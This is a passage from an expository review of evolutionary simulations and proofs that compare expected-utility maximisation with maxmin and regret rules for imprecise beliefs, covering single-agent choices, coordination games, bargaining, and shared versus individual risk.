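Galeazzi and Rich did 100 runs for each number of acts.

Distribution-regret minimisers usually took over the population when there were 3 acts, and EU maximisers usually did when there were 5 or 7. The random type died out quickly, and maxmin and realisation regret did poorly whatever the number of acts. In about half of the runs where imprecise types survived to the end, they held less than a tenth of the population, and Galeazzi and Rich suspect that longer runs would have eliminated them.

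The rule for deaths might have distorted these results, because killing the poorest tenth could reward steady earnings as well as high ones. Galeazzi and Rich therefore repeated the runs with the replicator dynamics, using the same problems and equal starting shares. This version has no grid or deaths and uses expected payoffs instead of actual ones. Distribution regret again won with 3 acts, and EU won with 5 or 7. They also found the same broad patterns with menus of 13 acts, but they report that check only for games, so we can't tell from it whether EU keeps its lead when agents decide alone.

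The design also makes it hard to say why the winner changes somewhere between 3 and 5 acts. The number of states rises with the number of acts, so a cell with 7 acts also has a more complicated set of probabilities. Either change could be helping the EU maximisers.

### The cost of a random belief

Galeazzi and Rich suggest that it matters more for a belief to be specific enough to act on than to contain the truth, even if a specific belief is almost surely a little wrong. This fits the results for 5 and 7 acts but doesn't explain why EU maximisation lost with 3 acts, which surprised them. One possible reason, which comes from a small example and not from Galeazzi and Rich, is that EU maximisers in the simulation pick their probabilities at random.

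Suppose again that the black-market seller delivers with a chance between 0.5 and 0.9, and that someone offers a ticket that pays 10 if the seller delivers. The true chance is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. Each EU buyer's belief is drawn independently from the same range, so it gives no information about where in that range the true chance is.

At a price of 6, an EU buyer takes the ticket if its belief is above 0.6, which happens three times in four. The ticket is worth 7 on average, so buying it gains 1 on average, and EU buyers gain an average of 0.75. The maxmin buyer declines because the ticket might be worth only 5. The distribution-regret buyer could lose at most 6 − 5 = 1 by buying and miss out on at most 9 − 6 = 3 by declining, so it buys and gains 1 on average.

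At a price of 8, buying loses 1 on average. A quarter of the EU buyers have a belief above 0.8 and buy, so the group's average is −0.25. The other two types decline and get 0. The last column of the table averages the gains over all prices from 5 to 9, with each price equally likely.

| Buyer | Average gain at price 6 | Average gain at price 8 | Average gain over all prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU with a randomly drawn belief | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.33 |
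| EU with a belief of 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Distribution regret | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Maxmin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A buyer who knows the true chance | 1.13 | 0.13 | 0.67 |

An EU buyer who always used the midpoint of the range, 0.7, would do exactly as well as the distribution-regret buyer. This is no accident. With two acts and two states, let *D*(*p*) be the expected utility of the first act minus that of the second, when *p* is the probability of one of the states. *D* is a straight line, so its extremes are at the ends of the range, which we can call *l* and *h*. Suppose the first act is better at *h* and the second is better at *l*. The largest regret from choosing the first act is −*D*(*l*), and the largest regret from choosing the second is *D*(*h*). The distribution-regret minimiser therefore chooses the first act if

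*D*(*l*) + *D*(*h*) > 0, which is the same as *D*((*l* + *h*) ÷ 2) > 0.

An EU maximiser at the midpoint chooses the first act exactly when the second inequality holds. If one act is better at both ends, the two agents agree.

Manski (2021), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, reached an equivalent condition in a medical setting. A clinician must choose between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively, and knows only that the chance of illness lies in some interval. The clinician minimises the largest possible regret by treating if the midpoint of the interval is above the chance of illness at which the two options are equally good, and monitoring if it is below.

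Manski also proved that the clinician can reduce the largest regret further by randomising. For the ticket at a price of 6, his formula gives a 0.75 probability of buying, the same as for EU buyers with random beliefs. Their expected regret is at most 0.75 for any chance in the range, while a buyer who always takes the ticket could have a regret of 1. Drawing a belief at random therefore guards quite well against the worst case. But under the replicator dynamics, success depends on average payoffs, and these buyers gain 0.75 on average, while agents who always buy gain 1.

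The match with the midpoint holds only for two acts and a set with a suitable middle, so it can't alone explain the simulation's three-act result. But it shows that distribution regret can beat EU maximisation without any special advantage from imprecise beliefs. In the example, the regret buyer wins because it acts as if it had a precise belief that is better than the EU buyers' beliefs.

### How a third option can hurt regret

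Adding an option can reverse the result. Suppose the ticket still costs 6, but buyers can instead pay 6 for a ticket that pays 20 if the seller defaults. The default ticket has an expected gain of 4 if the chance of delivery is 0.5, and an expected loss of 4 if the chance is 0.9. On average over the whole range, it breaks even.

| Act | Expected gain if the chance is 0.5 | Expected gain if the chance is 0.9 | Largest distribution regret |
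|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the delivery ticket | −1 | 3 | 5 |
| Buy the default ticket | 4 | −4 | 7 |
| Buy nothing | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The distribution-regret buyer now buys nothing and gains 0, because the new option raises the amount a buyer might forgo by choosing the delivery ticket, even though that ticket is as good as before. An EU buyer with a random belief takes the delivery ticket if the belief is above two thirds, which happens about 58 per cent of the time, and the default ticket otherwise. These buyers therefore gain about 0.58 on average, while an EU buyer at the midpoint still gains 1.

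Every option that is best somewhere in the set raises the standard against which regret is measured. A regret minimiser with many options may then choose a compromise that is never far from the best but seldom the best. This might partly explain why distribution regret loses its lead in larger menus, though one example with three acts isn't enough to establish that this happens on average with five random acts.

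### Where the single probability comes from

If EU maximisers do worse because of randomness in their beliefs, they should do better when they choose a probability more sensibly. Two earlier simulations by Paolo Galeazzi fit that prediction.

In *Play Without Regret* (Galeazzi, 2017), the precise agents considered every state equally likely, and the imprecise agents' sets contained every probability distribution. The program generated 100,000 problems, each with two to ten acts, two to ten states, and payoffs from 0 to 10. EU maximisers earned 6.661 on average, regret minimisers 6.318 (the two regret rules coincide when the set contains every distribution), and maxmin agents 6.237. An agent choosing at random would average 5. If EU maximisers and maxmin agents started in equal numbers and multiplied at these rates, there would be about 27 EU maximisers for each maxmin agent after fifty generations.

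This test strongly favoured EU, because the program also made every state equally likely. The precise agents had exactly the right probabilities, so by Okasha's proof no other rule could beat them on average. The figures are more useful as a measure of how much payoff an imprecise agent loses through complete ignorance, which was about 5 per cent with regret and 6 per cent with maxmin.

Galeazzi and Galeazzi (2020), in *The ecological rationality of decision criteria*, gave the precise agents a harder task. Each problem came with a set made from two, three or seven random probability distributions, and the EU maximiser used their average. The true distribution was also random. In the "good beliefs" cases, it was inside the set, either as one of those distributions or as a mixture of them. The simulations used menus of 2 to 15 acts, with 10,000 problems per run.

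With good beliefs, EU maximisation earned the most at every setting but one, and most of the differences were statistically significant. Distribution regret came second. The two rules tied when there were two acts and two distributions in the set. The average of two distributions is the midpoint between them, so by the argument above the two rules always choose the same act in that case.

The tie disappears with a third distribution because the EU maximiser averages all three, while a distribution-regret minimiser choosing between two acts considers only the lowest and highest. Suppose three friends put the chance of delivery at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The EU buyer uses their average, about 0.73, while the regret buyer behaves as if the chance were 0.7, the midpoint of 0.5 and 0.9. At a price of 7.2, the EU buyer would take the delivery ticket and the regret buyer would not.

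With 3 acts, EU beat distribution regret when it averaged the set of probabilities and lost when it drew one at random. This suggests that how an agent settles on a single probability affects whether selection favours it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two simulations also differ in other ways, including how they generate the sets and the true probabilities. Nobody seems to have added an averaging EU type to Galeazzi and Rich's grid to check whether distribution regret still wins with 3 acts.

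Larger menus favoured EU in both simulations. In the tests by Galeazzi and Galeazzi, only the EU maximiser's payoffs kept rising as the number of acts grew, regardless of how many distributions were in the set. The other rules earned slightly less when the menu was large and the set contained many distributions. These tests involved lone agents, unlike the 13-act check.

All of these comparisons are between combinations of a belief and a rule. An agent with a single probability would choose the same act by maxmin or either regret rule as by EU maximisation, so the rule makes a difference only when the agent has a set of probabilities. Galeazzi concludes from this that if agents usually have precise beliefs but occasionally cannot form one, selection will favour those that fall back on regret over those that fall back on maxmin. An agent that behaved as an EU maximiser almost all the time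 could therefore still owe its success to a rule for imprecise beliefs.

### Agents that never learn

In Galeazzi and Rich's simulation, the payoffs, the set of probabilities and the true probabilities in each cell stay the same for the whole run. With 200 agents on 400 cells, agents face each problem about 25 times in a generation and about 12,500 times in a run of 500 generations. They could estimate the true probabilities very accurately if they kept and shared records, but the sets never narrow. Galeazzi and Rich mention letting the sets shrink with experience as a possible extension.

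The results therefore apply most directly to agents that face many different problems and rarely the same one twice. When problems recur, both kinds of agent would learn, and it is an open question in this model which kind would gain more from learning. Some evidence on this comes from tests without selection, in which players bet alone on a coin of unknown bias.

In the tests in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025), a player watches four coin tosses before each of 1,000 bets and remembers all the earlier tosses. A precise player called Stan starts by treating every bias of the coin as equally likely. The imprecise players start with a set of priors, ranging from one that strongly expects heads to one that strongly expects tails. Stan did at least as well as every imprecise player. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, by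 Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, describes an earlier comparison with nine rules for imprecise players. A few matched Stan for some biases, but none did better for any. Stan was also better at avoiding net losses, even compared with players that could refuse to bet when they were unsure.

In one worked example, the coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, and eight of the first nine tosses have been heads. A bet on heads costs 0.7 and pays 1, and a bet on tails costs 0.3 and pays 1. Stan now puts the chance of heads at about 0.82 and bets on heads, for a true expected gain of 0.2. The imprecise player's set of probabilities for heads still runs from about 0.08 to 0.98. Its rule gives three quarters of the weight to the best case and one quarter to the worst, so it bets on tails, for a true expected loss of 0.2. With the same set, a distribution-regret minimiser would also bet on tails, and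 a maxmin agent would not bet at all.

The imprecise players are slow partly because of how the researchers set them up. Their most extreme priors respond to evidence as if the players had already seen about a hundred tosses, so nine more hardly change them. Peden and colleagues acknowledge that faster-learning priors would improve the players' results, but argue that such priors would misrepresent how little the players know at the start. Selection, however, depends on what agents earn, so imprecise agents with faster-learning priors would replace the slower ones if they earned more.

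### When the set misses the truth

The other generous assumption in the grid simulation is that the true distribution always belongs to the set. This seems to help maxmin and the regret rules, since they guard against every possibility in the set, but they still mostly lost.

But the program draws both the truth and the EU maximisers' beliefs at random from the set, so neither is skewed towards any particular state, and this helps EU. The results change in the two-option example with the delivery ticket at 6 if sellers often cheat newcomers and the true chance of delivery is always between 0.5 and 0.6. The set from 0.5 to 0.9 still contains the truth, but buying the ticket loses 0.5 on average. The distribution-regret buyer therefore gets −0.5, the EU buyers with random beliefs get about −0.38, and the maxmin buyer does best with 0. Maxmin's poor record in the simulations comes from worlds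 where the bad end of the range is no more likely than the good end.

Galeazzi and Galeazzi also tested what happens when the truth lies outside the set. Every rule earned less, and distribution regret no longer came second. The pattern resembled their results for games, where realisation regret did slightly better than EU with two or three acts, though the difference was rarely statistically significant. With five or more acts, EU did best.

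They doubt that this gives anyone a good reason to adopt realisation regret. The rule makes sense only for an agent that thinks its own beliefs are wrong, and such an agent could change those beliefs instead, for example by widening the set until it contained the truth. This argument works for someone who can reflect on their beliefs, but it is weaker for an animal or a trader who inherited both the set and the rule and cannot tell that the set is wrong.

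## Can imprecise beliefs win when payoffs depend on other agents?

When agents decide alone, the true probabilities don't depend on the rules they follow. For example, black-market sellers don't become less honest because more buyers use maxmin. In a game, each agent is uncertain about what another agent will do, which depends on the other agent's rule. A rule's payoff therefore depends on which other rules are common, and it can change as selection changes the population.

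### Stag or hare

In the Stag Hunt, a standard example in game theory, two hunters choose their prey separately. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone.

| Own act | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 3 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the hunters know nothing about each other, so an imprecise agent's set contains every probability from 0 to 1 that the partner hunts stag. The maxmin agent hunts hare, because hunting stag might bring nothing. The regret minimiser also hunts hare, because it could miss out on at most 1 by hunting hare but 2 by hunting stag. An EU maximiser who gives a stag-hunting partner probability *q* expects 3*q* from hunting stag, and therefore hunts stag only if *q* is above 2/3.

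Galeazzi and Rich use this game to show how EU maximisers can fall behind. If a third of the population follows each rule, and each EU agent's belief is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, then a third of the EU agents hunt stag. They make up one ninth of all hunters. A stag hunter earns 3 × 1/9, or about 0.33, on average, while every hare hunter earns 2, so the EU agents average 1.44. Even if they made up the whole population, they would average only 1.67, because two thirds of them would still hunt hare.

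The imprecise agents win here with a payoff of 2, although 3 was possible. If the EU agents all expected their partners to hunt stag and made up more than two thirds of the population, they would average more than 2 and take over. So caution does not guarantee good coordination. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) reports that earlier models with risk-neutral agents often settled on the "risk-dominant" outcome, the safer one when the partner is unpredictable, which in the Stag Hunt is hare. Risk-seeking agents are more likely to reach the higher-payoff outcome. That research concerns attitudes to risk rather than sets of probabilities, but a maxmin agent avoids the stag for much the same reason.

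Another of Galeazzi and Rich's examples rewards agents for choosing differently from their partners.

| Own act | Partner chooses I | Partner chooses II |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 2 |
| II | 5 | 0 |

With no information, the maxmin agent chooses I and the regret minimiser chooses II. The EU maximiser chooses II if it assigns a probability above 1/3 to its partner choosing I. With the same population as before, regret minimisers earn 2.22 on average, EU agents 2 and maxmin agents 1.56. But the regret minimisers' success cannot last, because they earn nothing when they meet each other.

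In a population of only EU agents with these random beliefs, a third would choose I. Both acts would then have an average payoff of 5/3, so a newcomer could do no better with either. The same is true of any two-act game that rewards choosing differently from the other player, because beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 1 produce the mix of acts at which both have the same average payoff. The variety of beliefs that makes it harder for EU agents to coordinate in the Stag Hunt helps them here.

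### Games drawn at random

Galeazzi and Rich next filled their grid with random two-player games, in which agents on neighbouring cells play each other. They kept the EU, maxmin, distribution-regret and random types, and added an altruist type, which maximises the expected sum of both players' payoffs.

With 3 acts, EU, maxmin and distribution regret did about equally well. With 7 acts, EU did best, but maxmin and distribution regret each survived to the end in about 20 per cent of runs. The imprecise types did somewhat better than when agents decided alone, although with more than 3 acts they seldom reached 90 per cent of the population. EU's lead was smaller when Galeazzi and Rich used replicator dynamics, and larger with 13 acts.

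The beliefs in these games are less reliable than those in the single-agent version, where the program drew the true probabilities from the agents' set. Here the program draws the set at random, independently of what partners do. Galeazzi and Rich suggest thinking of the set as a product of past experience, but the agents never have that experience.

In a game played in a large population, one agent's choice hardly changes how often partners choose each act. An agent who knows those frequencies and maximises expected utility given them therefore earns at least as much as anyone else facing the same partners, by the same reasoning as in Okasha's proof. The simulations compare rules for agents who don't know these frequencies.

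### Coordination games

The imprecise types did best in coordination games, where the best reply to any act is the same act. Galeazzi and Rich generated these games at random too. In every run, either maxmin or distribution regret quickly took over the population. Maxmin was the strongest rule with 3 acts, and the two were about equally strong with 5 or 7.

The contest may have been unfair to EU, which appears to lose badly. All imprecise agents have the same set of beliefs for a given game, so two maxmin agents always choose the same act unless there is a tie. Two EU agents have separate random beliefs, so they may choose different acts. The imprecise agents might be winning only because the program coordinated their beliefs in advance.

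Galeazzi and Rich ran three checks on this. In the first, they gave each imprecise agent a slightly different set by moving every corner of the original set by 0.05 in a random direction. The results hardly changed. But this is a mild change, because the shifted sets will usually still overlap a lot, while two EU agents can have beliefs from opposite ends of the set.

They then gave all the EU agents the same belief in each game, again drawn at random from the set. This is a stronger test because EU agents who meet now always coordinate. The EU agents still rarely survived, and maxmin or distribution regret usually won.

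To find out why, Galeazzi and Rich reduced the population to EU maximisers with a shared belief, distribution-regret minimisers and random agents. They concluded from these runs that imprecise types gain from each other's presence, and that EU agents often coordinate on worse outcomes. They compare this to two people who could meet at a bar or in its bathroom. Two EU agents may both go to the bathroom because each thinks the other is more likely to go there.

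### A worse meeting place

Two small games show how these effects work. In both, the imprecise agents' set contains every probability distribution over the partner's acts. The payoffs in the first are:

| Own act | Partner chooses I | Partner chooses II | Partner chooses III |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| II | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| III | 0 | 1 | 13 |

The maxmin agent chooses II, the only act whose payoff is always at least 1. The regret minimiser chooses III, where its largest regret is 11, compared with 12 for II and 13 for I. If the EU agents all give probability 1/2 to I and 1/4 to each of the others, they choose I, from which they expect a payoff of 6.

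Agents of all three types coordinate with their own type, but regret minimisers earn 13 when they do, maxmin agents 12 and EU agents 11. In a population with equal shares of the three types, EU agents average 4.33 and the other two types 4.67. After one generation, there are fewer EU agents, and regret minimisers then earn the most.

The regret minimiser finds the best outcome because missing the most valuable meeting would usually cause the largest regret. This doesn't explain maxmin's success, because a maxmin agent with no information compares the lowest payoff in each row. That payoff usually comes from failing to coordinate, so the agent mostly ignores how good the meetings are. The difference between 12 and 11 doesn't affect its choice of II over I in this game.

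A worse convention can also survive if it is common enough. In a population with only EU agents and regret minimisers, the EU agents would earn more than the regret minimisers as long as they made up over 54 per cent of the population, even though they all meet in the worst place.

In the other game, every successful meeting pays 10:

| Own act | Partner chooses I | Partner chooses II | Partner chooses III |
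|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| II | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| III | 2 | 2 | 10 |

Maxmin agents and regret minimisers both choose III, while EU agents who consider the partner's three acts equally likely choose I. Coordinating on III yields no more than coordinating on I, but the two imprecise types can coordinate with each other as well as with their own type. If each of the three types is a third of the population, imprecise agents get an average payoff of 7.33 and EU agents get 4.

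The regret minimisers lead mostly because the maxmin agents choose the same act as them. If there were no maxmin agents, and regret minimisers and EU agents were equally common, the regret minimisers would average 6 and the EU agents 5.5. The EU agents would be ahead if the third type chose the same act as them instead. An EU agent who knew that two thirds of its partners were choosing III would also choose III and earn 7.33.

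### When a near miss is good enough

In the coordination games so far, the payoff for missing a partner was random. But in many real situations, a near miss is better than a wide one. Two people looking for each other in a town are better off one street apart than five. Galeazzi and Rich modelled this with *N* numbered acts and the payoff

(*N* − 1)^*k* − |*i* − *j*|^*k*,

where *i* and *j* are the players' acts and *k* is a random number between 1/2 and 2. The table gives the payoffs for five acts.

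| Distance between the acts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff if *k* = 2 | 16 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Payoff if *k* = 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0 |

When *k* is above 1, the payoff is a concave function of distance, so a near miss reduces the payoff only a little and each further step reduces it more. When *k* is below 1, the function is convex, and the first step away reduces the payoff most. Galeazzi and Rich's article reverses these labels. This doesn't affect their results, because the simulations draw *k* from a range that includes both cases.

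Maxmin and distribution regret again won most of the runs, with distribution regret ahead. Galeazzi and Rich suggest that these rules favour central acts. An agent at act 3 of 5 is never more than two steps from its partner, while an agent at act 1 could be four steps away. An imprecise agent with no information therefore chooses the middle act and meets others who have done the same. An EU agent chooses the best act given its belief, and that act may be near one end.

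With 13 acts, distribution regret still tended to have the largest share, but it took over completely much less often, and every type except the random one sometimes survived.

### Agents that act alike

Altruists also survived some of the graded games with 7 acts. The two players always receive the same payoff in these games, so an altruist's goal is twice its own payoff, and it chooses the same act as an EU maximiser with the same belief. The simulation counts the two types separately, but they help each other to coordinate, just as maxmin agents and regret minimisers do in the game where every meeting yields 10.

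This makes the results depend on which types the researchers include. In the graded games, for example, the realisation-regret type that Galeazzi and Rich left out would always have chosen the same acts as maxmin. The best payoff against any partner is always (*N* − 1)^*k*, so an act's expected realisation regret is that constant minus its expected payoff. The act with the smallest worst-case regret therefore has the highest worst-case payoff.

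Leaving it out was reasonable, but including both maxmin and distribution regret in a coordination game raises the same concern about double counting. The runs with three types are the best evidence that imprecise agents can win without help from similar types. Galeazzi and Rich acknowledge that the outcome depends on which types are present and how they form their beliefs.

They also argue that coordination was especially important in human evolution, which would make coordination games more relevant than random ones. If so, rules that lose when agents decide alone could still have spread among our ancestors. But this argument works only if those ancestors couldn't predict one another, and people who live together for years learn where the others usually meet.

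### Regret instead of fitness

*Smart Representations* (Galeazzi and Franke 2017) studies what happens if utility can differ from fitness. All the agents use maxmin, but an agent's utility is either its fitness payoff or its regret, meaning its payoff minus the best payoff available against the partner's act. An agent's belief either gives each of the partner's acts the same probability or contains every probability distribution over those acts.

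An agent with the precise belief maximises expected utility, whether it has fitness utility or regret utility. An agent with the imprecise belief follows the usual maxmin rule if it has fitness utility and minimises regret if it has regret utility.

Galeazzi and Franke generated 100,000 symmetric games with two acts and payoffs from 0 to 10. EU maximisers and regret minimisers averaged about 6.66 against any of these types, while maxmin agents averaged about 6.49. The tie between EU maximisers and regret minimisers is another instance of the midpoint result from the black-market example, here with a midpoint of 1/2.

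They also proved that regret minimisers do better than maxmin agents whenever the payoffs of two-act games are drawn independently from one distribution with at least three possible values. The proof pairs each coordination game with the game produced by swapping its rows. For example, in the earlier game that rewards differing, act I pays 1 or 2 and act II pays 5 or 0. Swapping the rows produces a coordination game in which I pays 5 or 0 and II pays 1 or 2, and the two games are equally likely.

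In both games, the maxmin agent takes the row with 1 and 2, and the regret minimiser takes the row with 5 and 0. The partner switches acts between the two games, so each agent gets both numbers in its row, whichever type it meets. The maxmin agent gets 3 in total and the regret minimiser gets 5. A regret minimiser with no information always takes the row with the larger sum, so over such a pair of games it never does worse than a maxmin agent. For these types, playing a random assortment of two-act games is on average like betting on a fair coin, and the advantages of coordination cancel out.

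A second proof shows that realisation regret also beats maxmin when the set of probabilities is narrower, provided that payoffs can take any value in a range. The set can be arbitrarily narrow, as long as it contains more than one probability.

Neither proof shows that imprecise beliefs beat precise ones, and imprecise beliefs do worse when agents have more acts to choose from. When Galeazzi and Franke varied the number of acts from two to ten, EU maximisers earned about 6.93 against each other and 6.91 against regret minimisers. Regret minimisers earned about 6.57 against each other and 6.56 against EU maximisers. EU maximisers therefore do better whichever type is more common.

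Regret can still help agents who occasionally lack a precise belief, as it does when agents decide alone. Galeazzi and Franke considered agents who have precise beliefs 98 per cent of the time and are completely imprecise otherwise. Those with regret utilities earned 6.926, and those with fitness utilities 6.924. This difference is enough for regret utilities to take over eventually, but their share would take thousands of generations to double relative to that of fitness utilities. An earlier version, *Smart Transformations* (Galeazzi and Franke, 2015), found a similarly tiny advantage in two-act games when agents were imprecise 1 per cent of the time.

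Mutation can also make a difference between agents that behave identically. Galeazzi and Franke let an agent's utility and its belief mutate separately, each with a small probability. In two-act games, almost all populations ended up with these shares:

| | Precise belief | Imprecise belief |
|---|---|---|
| Regret utility | 39.8% | 28.9% |
| Fitness utility | 28.9% | 2.1% |

Three of these types make the same choices, and without mutation their final shares depend on where they started. Mutation separates them because some types have mutant offspring that earn less. An agent with a fitness utility that loses its precise belief becomes a maxmin agent and earns less, whereas an agent with a regret utility can lose its precise belief without harm.

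Selection can therefore favour one of two agents that act alike, if a mutation would harm one but not the other. Galeazzi and Franke emphasise that more than two thirds of the agents end up with regret utilities. But exactly the same proportion end up with precise beliefs, which protect against the maxmin combination equally well.

### Getting ahead of the others

A rule can also spread by harming its rivals more than itself. Schipper (2020), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Optimism, Pessimism, and Complete Ignorance*, studied small populations in which everyone plays against everyone else. A type is stable if a single agent of another type can't end up with a higher payoff than the rest. Agents value each act by the formula

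δ · [α · best payoff + (1 − α) · worst payoff] + (1 − δ) · expected payoff.

Here δ is the agent's degree of ignorance and α is its degree of optimism. An agent with δ = 0 is an EU maximiser. An agent with δ = 1 is completely ignorant and considers only the best and worst possible outcomes. If it is also completely pessimistic (α = 0), it is a maxmin agent whose set of beliefs contains every probability distribution.

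Schipper's results depend on how one player's actions affect the others' incentives. In some games, the more one player does, the less the others gain by doing more. For example, when firms sell the same product, one firm's output lowers the price for all of them. Under certain further conditions, games of this kind have a stable type that is optimistic and completely ignorant. In other games, one player's effort makes the others' efforts more worthwhile. There, again under further conditions, complete ignorance with extreme pessimism is stable.

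One of Schipper's examples has two firms that each produce between 0 and 50 units. The price is 100 minus their total output, and a firm's costs are half the square of its own output. A completely ignorant optimist acts as if its rival will produce nothing, and makes 33.3 units. An EU firm correctly predicts its rival's output and chooses the best reply, which is 25 units against another EU firm and 22.2 against an optimist. The profits are:

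| Own type | Rival is an EU firm | Rival is an optimist |
|---|---|---|
| EU firm | 938 | 741 |
| Optimist | 926 | 556 |

When the two types meet, the optimist earns 926 and the EU firm 741, so the EU firm falls behind. But whichever type its rival is, a firm earns more as an EU firm than as an optimist. So if a large population of firms met in random pairs and multiplied according to their profits, the EU firms would take over. Schipper points out that the results may not carry over to large populations with random matching, and in this example the other type wins.

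Pessimists can be stable for similar reasons. In another example, two people each contribute between 0 and 1 to a joint project. Each receives a quarter of the square of the total, minus half of their own contribution. If both contribute 1, each ends up with 0.5. A pessimist acts as if the other will contribute nothing, so it contributes nothing either, and two pessimists get nothing. But someone who contributes 1 alongside a pessimist does worse than the pessimist, losing 0.25 while the pessimist gains 0.25. The pessimist doesn't have to be completely ignorant for this to happen, since giving the worst case a weight of one half is enough.

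Schipper attributes these results to commitment. A completely ignorant agent never changes its act in response to what others do, so a rival has to adapt to it. Imprecision isn't essential here, because an EU firm that was permanently certain its rival would produce nothing would also produce 33.3 units and do as well against the others as the optimist does.

The analysis also doesn't model population dynamics. It shows that a lone newcomer cannot do better than an established type, but not that the established type would spread if it started out rare.

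### Bargaining and information

The agents in these models don't learn from their partners' choices. Klein, Marx and Scheller (2020), in *Rationality in context*, simulated agents who do, and found that EU maximisation can leave them with bad information.

In the model, two agents must agree how to divide a surplus of 4 per round. Each can demand 3 or 1. If both demand 3, they get nothing that round and bargain again in the next. If both demand 1, they get 2 each. Once they agree, they keep the same division until the pair splits up, after 10 to 20 rounds in total. The agents differ in how long they hold out before accepting 1.

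An agent who outlasts its partner learns exactly when the partner gave in. But an agent who gives in first learns only that the partner would have held out longer, so it can't tell whether the partner was about to give in or never would have.

The simulation began with 20 agents of each of five types:

- EU maximisers estimate how long others hold out and choose the most profitable limit for the next deal.
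- Maximin agents always give in immediately.
- Maximax agents never give in.
- Experimenters act as EU maximisers in 90 per cent of their deals and never give in during the rest.
- Increase–decrease agents hold out a round longer after a win and a round less after a loss.

Experimenters earned more than EU maximisers in every setting Klein and colleagues tried. Maximin agents earned the least in the main comparison. Either Experimenters or Maximax agents came first, depending on the settings.

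Experimenters succeeded at least partly because of what they learned while holding out. To separate this from the effect of toughness, Klein and colleagues added a type that was equally tough but ignored this information. It earned significantly less than the Experimenters. The EU maximisers gave in early, which biased their evidence about how long others would hold out.

This is a problem for EU maximisers that look only one deal ahead. One that planned over all its future deals would value better information and sometimes hold out to get it. Experimenters also have precise beliefs, so their success doesn't favour imprecision.

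The ranking changed when agents had to pay a fixed cost of living every round. Agents started with between 5 and 20 units of wealth, and when one went bankrupt, a copy of a randomly chosen survivor replaced it. At costs between 0.3 and about 1.1, Maximin agents survived best, even though they still earned the least on average.

A Maximin agent receives at least 1 in every round, so it can't go bankrupt if the cost of living is 1 or less. The other types earn more on average, but a series of long disputes can bankrupt them before the profits arrive. The number of Maximin agents fell sharply when the cost of living was between 1.2 and about 1.4. This is roughly what one would expect, because a Maximin agent usually gets 1, and gets 2 when it meets one of the other 19 Maximin agents, so it averages about 1.2 per round.

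These Maximin agents follow a fixed habit, and no beliefs affect their choices, so their success is evidence for cautious behaviour but not directly for imprecise beliefs. Their success also depends on wealth. Among agents who started with an extra 50 units, Maximin had no advantage at moderate living costs, because the other types could afford to wait out a run of bad deals.

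## Does it matter whether the whole population shares the same luck?

In the bargaining model, a run of bad deals could ruin an agent before its profits arrived. A whole type can be ruined in a similar way if its members share the same luck. Uncertainty is idiosyncratic if it is resolved independently for each individual, like whether a black-market seller is honest, and common if it is resolved the same way for everyone, like whether the police raid the market. When uncertainty is common, the rule with the highest expected fitness need not spread fastest.

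Sadowski and Sarver (2019), in *Adaptive Preferences*, illustrate this with two types that face the same odds. In every period, each individual multiplies by 2 or by 4, with equal probability. Members of one type have independent luck, so in a large population about half of them get 2 and half get 4. The type therefore triples each period and grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 over two periods. Members of the other type all get the same result in any given period. In the long run, about half of their periods are good, and a good period and a bad one together multiply their numbers by 2 × 4 = 8. After twenty periods, the type with independent luck will typically be about 3.2 times as large as the other.

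Both types have the same expected size. After two periods, the type with shared luck has grown by a factor of 4, 8, 8 or 16, which averages 9. Over time, this average depends more and more on rare histories with unusually many good periods. Raising the good result to 4.2 would give the type with shared luck the higher expected size, but it would still almost surely fall behind eventually, because a good and a bad period together would multiply its numbers by only 8.4.

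### The long-run growth rate

Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, worked out which attitude to risk is fittest when agents face both shared and individual luck. Let ω be the common state, such as the weather, and *μ*(ω) its probability. Let *s* be an individual's own luck, and *f*(ω, *s*) the number of offspring the individual leaves, counting the individual itself if it survives.

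1. Everyone faces the same ω in a given period, so the first step is to average over individuals: *G*(ω) = Σ *p*(*s* | ω) · *f*(ω, *s*), summed over *s*. In a large population, the type's numbers multiply by almost exactly *G*(ω).
2. Over many periods, the numbers multiply by the product of these factors. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.
3. In the long run, state ω occurs in a fraction *μ*(ω) of periods. The average logarithm per period therefore approaches

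long-run growth rate = Σ *μ*(ω) · ln *G*(ω), summed over the common states.

With independent luck, the long-run growth rate in the example is ln 3, or about 1.10. With shared luck, it is half of ln 2 plus half of ln 4, or about 1.04. Independent luck averages out across individuals before the logarithm is taken, so it doesn't lower the growth rate. Shared luck doesn't average out this way, and because the logarithm flattens as its argument rises, a bad shared state lowers the growth rate more than an equally large improvement raises it. Sadowski and Sarver prove that a type with a higher long-run growth rate eventually outnumbers a slower one by any margin, with probability 1.

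No real population can triple forever, but Robson and Samuelson (2019) argue in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* that the formula still predicts which type wins if the types' growth rates keep the same order when the environment is nearly full.

An individual that follows this criterion can look irrational. It should prefer an independent gamble on 1.9 or 3.9 offspring to a shared gamble on 2 or 4 at the same odds, even though both outcomes are lower. This is because 2.9 × 2.9 = 8.41 is more than 2 × 4 = 8. Robson pointed out that selection can favour such dominated gambles, which an agent who cared only about its own offspring would never choose. Robson and Robalino conclude that the favoured preferences are not purely selfish, since they depend on how other people fare in the same state.

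This refutes expected utility only if the outcome is defined as one individual's number of offspring. If the outcome is the growth of the whole type, the fittest type is an EU maximiser, because it maximises the expected logarithm of *G*.

### Ellsberg's urn when everyone has the same urn

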